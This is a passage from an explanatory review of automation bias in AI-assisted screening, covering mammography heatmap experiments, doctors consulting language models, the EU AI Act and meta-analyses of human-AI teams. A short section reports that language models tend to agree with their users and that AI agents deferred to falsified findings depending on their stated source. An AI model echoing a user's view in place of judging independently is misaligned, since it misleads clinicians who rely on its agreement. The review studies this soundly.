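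People may also misread an AI's score. Pesapane warns radiologists that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer, because developers can choose any scale that ranks cases in the right order. Telling users the AI's overall accuracy avoids that confusion but does not show them which answers are wrong. Face matchers who knew that their algorithm was 97.6% accurate still overrode many of its correct answers.

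### Practice with errors and inserted test cases

Training could show people the AI's errors before they meet them at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tried this with 24 participants in a process-control simulation. Those who experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Trying to change attitudes directly looks less promising. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a small pilot with mammograms, found that encouraging different attitudes towards AI made no significant difference to radiologists' errors.

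Airports project stored images of threats onto X-rays of bags partly to train screeners on the job. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million such images in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The images were shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When a screener reported a threat, the system immediately showed whether it was a projection. Screeners who found more projected threats were also more likely to find real weapons and dummy bombs in covert tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 46% higher odds of passing.

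Scores based on about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison of groups, but decisions about an individual, such as ordering her to retrain, required at least 160 to 320 images. Screeners found projected threats more easily than real ones, perhaps because some projections look artificial. Their scores rose over the four years, but they may simply have learned to recognise the stored images, so the study does not prove that the system trains people.

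The X-ray machines in that study had no automatic explosives detection, so the scores don't measure reliance on AI. A hospital could adapt the method by inserting mammograms with cancers that its AI misses. If one mammogram in a hundred were inserted, a reader would have to read 10,000 to see 100 of them. Feedback could also do harm. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned the result of every case became even more reluctant to report rare targets. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe after a message that the threat she saw was not a projection.

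Pesapane recommends that radiologists write a one-line note whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, they would have a record of where the software fails on their own patients. He also tells them to notice when they are reading faster, as the Stockholm radiologists did.

### Accountability and the EU AI Act

People who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to check advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that participants made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But the incentive depends on what people are accountable for. A screener whose manager punishes only missed targets has a reason to send every doubtful bag for a search, while one whose manager counts only bags per hour has a reason to accept the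 AI's answer.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to rely on the system too much. When software picks someone out of a crowd or a database by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

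The article does not prescribe the timing of advice, an alarm threshold or a checking step. Requiring awareness is also weak protection by itself. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A regulator would learn more by asking developers to test how often professionals accept the system's wrong advice and reject its correct advice.

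As passed, the Act applied these duties to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Employers and hospitals should therefore check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

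## Heatmaps, explanations and written advice

An AI can also give reasons for its advice. Image software usually does this with a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that most influenced the result, while a language model writes a paragraph. The EU AI Act's oversight rules give developers a legal reason to provide some form of explanation. A screener has the narrower need to know which advice is wrong.

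Designers hope that explanations will help readers catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI rates a mammogram as suspicious and the heatmap highlights a fold of skin, the reader can dismiss the rating. But explanations could just as plausibly have the opposite effect. A reader who sees an explanation may find the AI's advice more convincing and look less carefully, whether or not the explanation is any good.

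Both predictions could be right in different tasks. One proposal is that an explanation helps when it makes checking the advice easier than doing the task alone. For example, checking a path drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. An outline around the barrel and trigger of a pistol in a suitcase is also quick to check. But a heatmap over a patch of dense breast tissue doesn't make checking easier in this way, because the reader still has to decide whether the patch is cancer.

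Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters illustrates how easier checking could reduce errors. In the earlier example, a recruiter with an 85% accurate AI studied 49% of résumés and got 1.6% of decisions wrong. If an explanation halved the effort of studying a résumé without making the check less reliable, she would study 62% of them and get only 0.6% wrong. If the explanation only made her surer of the AI, she would study fewer résumés and make more mistakes.

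Some evidence fits the proposal. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which automation bias grew as advice became harder to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the effect of explanations depended on the task. On visual pattern puzzles, seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but adding an explanation only made them more confident. On questions from the law-school admission test, explanations by a language model did best at helping people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Explanations may have helped more there because a reader can follow a written argument about a logic question step by step, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

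### The Milan heatmap experiment

The best result for heatmaps comes from Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. Six breast radiologists in Milan read the same 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and then with the recommendation and a heatmap. Half the mammograms showed cancer. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one BI-RADS category. The radiologists saw half of this altered advice before making their own decision and half afterwards. The percentages and adjusted odds ratios below come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Each odds ratio is the odds of following wrong advice with a heatmap divided by the odds without one.

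| When radiologists saw the wrong advice | Followed it, no heatmap | Followed it, with heatmap | Odds ratio from these counts | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before their own decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| After their own decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The adjusted ratios from the statistical model imply a weaker effect than the raw counts do. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, whereas the counts show 18%. AuntMinnieEurope does not explain the gap. Differences between radiologists should not account for it, because every radiologist took part in every phase, and adjusting for such differences usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. The confidence interval (0.44 to 0.71) is also narrower than 180 readings per condition would usually give. Perhaps the model included other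 readings or adjusted for something that changed between phases. It is safer to quote the smaller effect.

A bigger problem is that the heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had seen every mammogram twice and worked with this AI on all 200. A month later, they may have forgotten the images but still remembered that the AI makes mistakes. Practice may therefore explain part of the fall, just as the order of the rounds may explain part of the Nottingham result.

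The planted errors may also have been unusually easy to spot with a heatmap. The software computes the heatmap from the AI's processing of the image. If the researchers changed only the category, the heatmap still matched the original category, and its mismatch with the new one could have revealed the error. When a real AI mistakes a scar for a tumour, the heatmap and the category will match, because the same mistake produced both.

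When radiologists saw wrong advice first, the least experienced followed it most often, in 41.7% of cases without heatmaps and 20.0% with them. The most experienced followed it in 30.0% of cases without heatmaps and about one in six with them. There were only two radiologists at each level, so the gap between the least and most experienced without heatmaps amounts to seven readings out of 60.

### Errors that explanations did not expose

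A much larger experiment found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased AI. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose nine patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The Hospitalist reports that 226 saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone. A standard AI with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse that drop.

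These explanations should have alerted clinicians to the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the AI and been no worse off than without it. But the participants were not specialists in reading images and may not have understood the explanations. The Milan radiologists read mammograms for a living, so they could probably check a heatmap much more easily.

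Explanations can also make both good and bad advice persuasive. RSNA describes a chest X-ray experiment that compared local explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI's diagnosis, with global ones, which showed how the AI reached its diagnoses more generally. When the AI was right, physicians were accurate in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Physicians with local explanations also tended to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

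The local explanations may still have been the better choice. Compared with global explanations, they raised physicians' accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 2.5 points when the AI was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, physicians would be right about 86% of the time with local explanations and 79% with global ones. A hospital might accept some extra over-reliance for that gain, unless the errors that explanations make more convincing are the most dangerous ones. These figures don't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

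Heatmaps may add little once the reader has seen the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time working alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap, and the last gain was not significant. The heatmap came last here too, so the practice readers had gained by then did not produce a large improvement. But overall accuracy can hide a change in how people respond to wrong advice, which the Milan experiment measured.

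The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the better studies, 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how the image would have to change for the AI to change its answer, scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. These scores don't show whether people caught more of the AI's errors.

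Some favourable studies cannot distinguish the two predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the advice was right. In such an experiment, anything that makes the advice more persuasive will make people more accurate.

An explanation can help even when its conclusion is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both they and the AI had been wrong, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation, presumably because it drew their attention to something in the report that they had overlooked. A heatmap could do the same for a radiologist by pointing to a tumour that the AI had graded too low.

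### The case against explainable AI

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should give up trying to explain opaque models to their users. They criticize post-hoc explanations, in which, once the AI has given its answer, a second, simpler method approximates what it did. They argue that if the approximation were perfect, the AI would not have been opaque, and that if it is imperfect, the user cannot tell where it misrepresents the AI. They also cite a study by Hoffman of 34 systems that produced explanations, which found that most of the explanations were shallow. Few systems let users explore and adapt the explanations interactively, although doing so helped understanding most.

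Their argument matters more to an engineer, who needs to know what the AI computed in order to repair it, than to a screener. A mammogram reader has to decide whether to recall a woman, and a roughly accurate heatmap may still direct the reader to the right place. The danger is that a heatmap can look sensible when the AI responded to something else, and the reader has no easy way to detect that.

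Afroogh and colleagues would replace explanations with checks by qualified experts, who would compare AI predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes and certify systems that perform well. Screening programmes should do this anyway. But a hospital can learn from certification only how often the AI is wrong, not which of today's mammograms it has misjudged. Afroogh and colleagues exempt models simple enough to understand directly from their criticism, and they accept that post-hoc tools can help developers find faults.

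Developers can also tell people about an AI's weaknesses before they use it. In the skin lesion experiment by Ventura and colleagues, some participants learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output even though the lesion was the same. They also saw one confident and one unconfident prediction. Their ratings of individual cases matched the AI's performance better on several measures than the ratings of people who had seen no examples did, but their general trust in the system was no better calibrated.

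It is unclear whether the warning itself made the difference, because the ratings of people who saw the same two examples without it did not differ significantly from either group's. The mix of right and wrong predictions that people happened to see accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Participants only rated the predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a warning would lead anyone to reject wrong advice. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, videos about the pitfalls of medical AI were among the methods that made no significant difference.

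### Doctors who consult language models

A language model gives its advice and explanation in the same text, and it can write as smoothly about a wrong diagnosis as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

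Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the harm was confined to the three altered cases, the physicians given flawed advice lost about 28 points on those. Part of this loss is the missing benefit of correct advice, because the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than no AI. The course evidently did not fully protect physicians from errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

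Real errors are less frequent than planted ones, so the balance of helpful and harmful changes can look much better in studies of real errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, but they also gave up their own answer 35.4% of the time when they had been right and the model was wrong. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one, mainly because the first situation arose about 170 times and the second only about 65 times (counts inferred from the percentages).

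In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues compared ways of presenting the advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Where the table gives a range, the figure depended on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

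| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Wrong advice they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did make better decisions overall, but GPT-4 was also right about one more case in 20 when it reasoned step by step. That case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in one analysis that adjusted for whether the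 advice was correct, but it showed no significant benefit in another that used only cases in which all three versions were equally right or wrong.

The list of five is more worrying. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists may take a list for a complete set of possibilities and stop looking for others. The comparison between formats is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in each. Radiologists given the best format were more accurate than those without AI, but GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

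Language models can also cite sources for users to check. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, a model with internet search seemed to help inexperienced readers more than an ordinary web search did. But 5.4% of its responses contained false or misleading statements, and it cited an average of 13 sources per case. Reading them all may well take longer than working out the diagnosis. A rationale that names one visible feature at one location on the scan would be much easier for a radiologist to verify.

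### Fluency, stated confidence and agreement

The value of a model's second opinion could depend on how well the model writes, how confident it claims to be and how readily it agrees with its user. Researchers have studied the quality of its reasoning and its stated confidence with doctors diagnosing patients, but the trials described here did not involve screening. The experiment closest to screening, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 radiology residents on breast imaging. The residents read written reports of 15 invented cases, so they had no mammograms to check for a missed cancer.

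Fluent writing may make a weak argument seem strong. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study at Seoul National University Hospital in which ten readers interpreted 100 chest imaging cases, first without AI. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that they then read each case with the diagnosis and rationale of one of two language models, assigned at random. One model was right in 76% of cases and the other in 27%. With higher-quality rationales, readers were less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (1.71). In one case, a model gave a persuasive rationale for the wrong kind of tumour, and four of the five readers who saw it accepted the diagnosis.

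Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54). This fits the idea that an explanation helps people who can easily check it, and it fits the contrast between the Milan radiologists and the hospital clinicians who saw a biased AI. But the researchers did not assign good and bad rationales at random. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easy to argue for and hard to reject, so case difficulty could explain part of the link between good rationales and mistakes.

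A clumsily written rationale can still contain a good argument, so fluency is separate from quality. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse. A fair test would give doctors the same wrong diagnosis and reasons in fluent and awkward versions.

A model's stated confidence helps only if it is higher when the model is right. In the Seoul study, high model confidence was associated with much higher odds that readers would use the advice well (odds ratio 3.82), though the association was weaker among experts.

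Confidence ratings can also come from outside the model that gives the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's score on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

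The case ratings probably accounted for most of the effect, because an overall score can't show which answers are wrong, but the trial did not test the two cues separately. The trial may also make this method look better than it is, because the errors were planted, and other models can easily detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into a good answer. If all the models share a mistake, for instance because they learned from similar texts, the doctor will see a green light on a wrong answer.

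Language models also tend to agree with their users, which makes their agreement less informative. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure of a diagnosis and asks a model that agrees with 90% of her right diagnoses and 30% of her wrong ones. If it agrees, she should become 88% sure. If the model instead repeats her view half the time and judges independently the other half, it will agree with 95% of her right diagnoses and 65% of her wrong ones, so its agreement should make her only 77% sure. Its disagreement is as strong a warning as before, but she will get that warning for only 35% of her wrong diagnoses instead of 70%.

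Everett and colleagues saw signs of this problem when the AI's supposedly independent list repeated diagnoses that doctors had typed into the chat. Their trial did not measure how much more confident doctors became when the model repeated their diagnoses. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports a pilot audit of AI agents instead of doctors. The agents took a position on a medical image, then had to defend or revise it after receiving a false finding. Their response depended on the finding's stated source. Before buying a model, a hospital could run a similar check by giving it the same case with a correct opinion from the doctor, a wrong opinion and no opinion.

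A model can repeat a doctor's mistake even if it has no tendency to agree with her. In a brain MRI study by Schramm and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much*, 12 readers wrote down what they saw on 40 scans, and a language model suggested diagnoses from their notes. The model was more accurate when the notes came from experienced readers, but those readers gained less from its help. If a reader overlooks a lesion, she leaves it out of her notes, and the model cannot find it. A mammogram reader who described an image to a chatbot would have the same problem, whereas software that analyses the mammogram itself could still find the cancer she missed.

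## Pooled results of human-AI experiments

AI advice helped people match faces, made little difference on average to chest X-ray readings, and misled mammogram readers in Nottingham. A meta-analysis averages many such experiments to find the typical result and the features that separate the successes from the failures.

### A common scale for different experiments

One experiment may count correctly sorted photographs and another may measure the error in predicted house prices, so researchers first convert the results to a common scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual participants' scores vary. A correction keeps small experiments from exaggerating the effect:

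g = (team's average − baseline average) ÷ standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4 × degrees of freedom − 1))

With two separate groups, the degrees of freedom are the number of participants minus 2. Suppose 20 people working alone get 70% of answers right, 20 others working with an AI get 76%, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Then g is 0.6 before the correction and 0.59 after it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the same 6-point gain would give a g of 0.29. A hospital therefore needs the original figures to convert g into cancers found.

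### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest study of this kind before generative AI became common, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many tested several designs, which gave 370 comparisons. The middle row of the table comes from the supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024).

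| Person with AI compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever of the two was better | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

On average, then, there was augmentation but not complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy".

Teams beat the person, and if anything beat the AI, but lost to the better of the two. This can happen because the better one differs between experiments. Suppose the person scores 60 in one experiment, the AI 80 and the team 75. In another, the person scores 80, the AI 60 and the team 78. The person and the AI both average 70 and the team averages 76.5, but the better of the two scores 80 each time. This baseline is also slightly harsh because, when the person and the AI are about equally good, whichever happens to do better in the experiment becomes the standard for the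 team.

Results varied widely around the average. In 140 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks (44%), the human-AI team was more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The pooled loss therefore does not reliably predict the result in any one workplace, and it is consistent with the child-protection trial in which people and AI complemented each other.

### Who was stronger alone

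Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. This table always compares the human-AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Experiments in which | Comparisons | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was stronger than the person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The person was stronger than the AI | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
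| People made a decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| People created something, such as a text | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The answer was yes or no | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| The material was images | 164 | 0.07 | −0.22 to 0.36 |

Two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues illustrate how the relative strength of people and AI affects their combined accuracy. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. On the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. Overriding the AI lost them four more right answers per hundred than it gained, so they did not meet the condition that more than half of a person's overrides must be right. At 55%, they were barely better than guessing and had little to add to the AI's answers.

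When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People using the AI must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 mistakes it made per hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

That is plausible, but part of the reversal follows from the definitions. When the person is stronger than the AI, any improvement on the person's performance means the team beats both. When the AI is stronger, the same improvement may leave the team well short of the AI. Separate analyses of the two groups support this. Compared with working alone, people gained 0.73 from a stronger AI and 0.39 from a weaker one. A stronger AI seems to help people more, even though it is harder for the team to beat. The researchers also had not included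 relative strength among the features they registered in advance.

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing or drawing includes routine parts that an AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. On most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision, and the person then makes the final choice.

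Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, the AI classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and left the rest to people, much as in the hospital that Agarwal and colleagues simulated. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote by themselves.

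### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Showing that a human-AI team outperforms the person alone is much easier than showing that it outperforms both the person and the AI alone. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Korean experiment with 200 mammograms in which AI support raised the AUC of breast specialists from 81% to 88% and that of general radiologists from 68% to 83%. These are large improvements, but both groups still scored below the AI alone, which reached 92%.

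The article *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* reports that teams of doctors and AI outperform either working independently, but the examples that follow support only the easier claim that doctors do better with AI than without it. MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024) understates the teams' results when it reports that teams on average did not surpass AI working alone. The pooled estimate was slightly positive when teams were compared with AI alone, and negative only when they were compared with the better of the human or the AI.

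In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee raised a related objection to the manuscript's use of "weak synergy" for a team that outperforms the person alone but not the AI alone. The referee pointed out that people also do better with Google or PowerPoint, and nobody calls that synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and changed the term to "human augmentation".

The right baseline depends on the choice an organisation faces. If the law requires a person to decide, the organisation needs to know whether the AI improves that person's decisions. If the organisation could let the AI decide alone, it also needs to know whether adding a person helps.

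### How far the results apply to screening

Screening consists of decisions, often yes-or-no decisions about images. In the meta-analysis, yes-or-no tasks produced some of the worst results and image tasks came out about even, so the pooled figures don't clearly predict results for a mammogram reader or a baggage officer.

Many of the participants were not professionals. The supplement lists 235 comparisons with experts and 135 with non-experts, but it also says that 164 of the comparisons used crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Few crowdworkers would count as experts, so the expert and non-expert labels are probably swapped, and experts took part in about 135 of the 370 comparisons. The average loss was 0.23 in both groups. The search may also have missed medical studies, because it looked for abstracts with terms such as "experiment" or "user study", and radiologists often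 call their experiments "reader studies". Following citations would have recovered only some of the missed studies.

Vaccaro and colleagues did not record how common targets were or how serious each error would be, so their data cannot show how many experiments were realistic in these respects. Few can have made targets as rare as cancers are in breast screening, since some experiments used as few as 15 images and others no more than about 500.

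Another referee objected that average performance misses the main reason for keeping people involved in radiology or bail decisions, to prevent rare but disastrous errors. The journal's editors also asked for a response to this objection. Vaccaro and colleagues added a passage recommending measures that weight each error by how serious it is, and suggested that the comparison with the person alone suits high-stakes work.

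That reply accepts the objection but does not resolve it, because the researchers did not reanalyse any results by how serious the errors were. An average gain over the person alone can also hide rare disasters. The reader in the earlier example who found three fewer cancers than the AI would still count as a success on accuracy. But the referee assumed that people catch an AI's rare errors. The Nottingham readers often did not, and neither did the face matchers whose algorithm made mistakes on easy pairs.

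### Explanations, feedback and publication bias

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor confidence displays made a significant difference to how human-AI teams performed relative to the better of the human or the AI alone. The effect size (g) for that comparison was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with confidence displays and −0.29 without them. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to pay less attention to such features and more to how people and AI divide the work.

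Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this advice may be premature. They reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten told participants whether their answers had been right. When participants had explanations but no feedback, the human-AI team performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.31. With both, the team performed better by 0.30, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

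The positive figure comes from 24 comparisons, and no study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain it. The discouraging figure probably applies better to screening, since most screeners find out late or never whether they were right.

Publication bias probably inflates the measured gain of human-AI teams over the person alone. If researchers and journals drop small experiments with disappointing results, the small ones that remain will show unusually large gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when comparing the team with the person alone (augmentation), but not when comparing it with the better of the person and the AI (complementarity). They did not correct their figures for it, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. Publication bias is less likely to explain the team's loss against the better of the two, since it would more likely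 favour experiments where the team did better.

### Newer AI and studies of clinicians

The age of the AI systems is a more serious limitation. The loss was 0.59 for simpler models but only 0.02 for deep learning, the technique behind modern image software. Results also improved with year of publication, from −0.56 in 2020 to 0.11 in 2023, so the problem may have been disappearing.

People working with generative AI still do worse, on average, than the better of people alone or AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results, and there are plans to keep updating it. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61) but fell short of the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35 (0.18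 to 0.52). Without outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

Of the 1,955 comparisons, 171 (9%) included the AI's own performance, so the other 91% cannot show whether the person added anything to the AI. Dividing the work was again associated with better results. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, contrary to the 2024 finding, but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. An AI from a different developer checked samples of 30 papers. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no incorrect figures in the extracted results. The analysis covers only generative AI, so it leaves out the image software that most breast screening trials have tested.

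Meta-analyses consistently find that AI tends to help clinicians, but most cannot test complementarity, which is whether clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, pooled 23 studies of chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans. With AI, sensitivity rose from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. Because both improved, readers were not just recalling more people. But there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies in the wider review, and many test sets had a high proportion of positive cases. In one, 118 of 169 X-rays showed a nodule. Zhao and colleagues did not pool the AI's performance alone, so their pooled results cannot test complementarity.

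*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* reports pooled results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Sensitivity was 83%, 89% and 88% respectively, and specificity was 92% or 93% for each. This suggests that people do better with AI than without it, but no better than AI alone (augmentation without complementarity). However, the figures come from largely different sets of studies, and only three studies tested people with AI.

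There is even less evidence on clinicians who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies for *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*. Pooled results from two of them showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points in diagnosis and management scores, but the predicted result of a new study ranged from a 32-point loss to a 41-point gain. Clinicians using a model did not always do better than the model alone.

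European breast screening programmes need a different baseline, because two radiologists already read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations and compared AI-supported reading with ordinary double reading. Cancer detection was almost identical (a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.07), and so were recalls (1.00, from 0.88 to 1.15). A programme that found as many cancers with fewer readings would save radiologists' time, even though the result looks like no gain by the standards of the other meta-analyses.

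## Breast screening programmes using AI

American clinics adopted computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, before large studies had shown whether it helped in everyday screening. The Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998 after promising results on test sets. In 2001, radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. By 2015, the software cost American health care over $400 million a year.

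In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported what happened at seven facilities that had started using it between 1998 and 2002.

| | Before the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Using the signal detection formulas, *d*′ was 2.15 before the software was introduced and 2.13 after, so the radiologists seem to have recalled women more readily without getting better at recognising cancer. When the researchers included 36 facilities without the software and adjusted for differences in patients and staff, overall accuracy was lower with the software.

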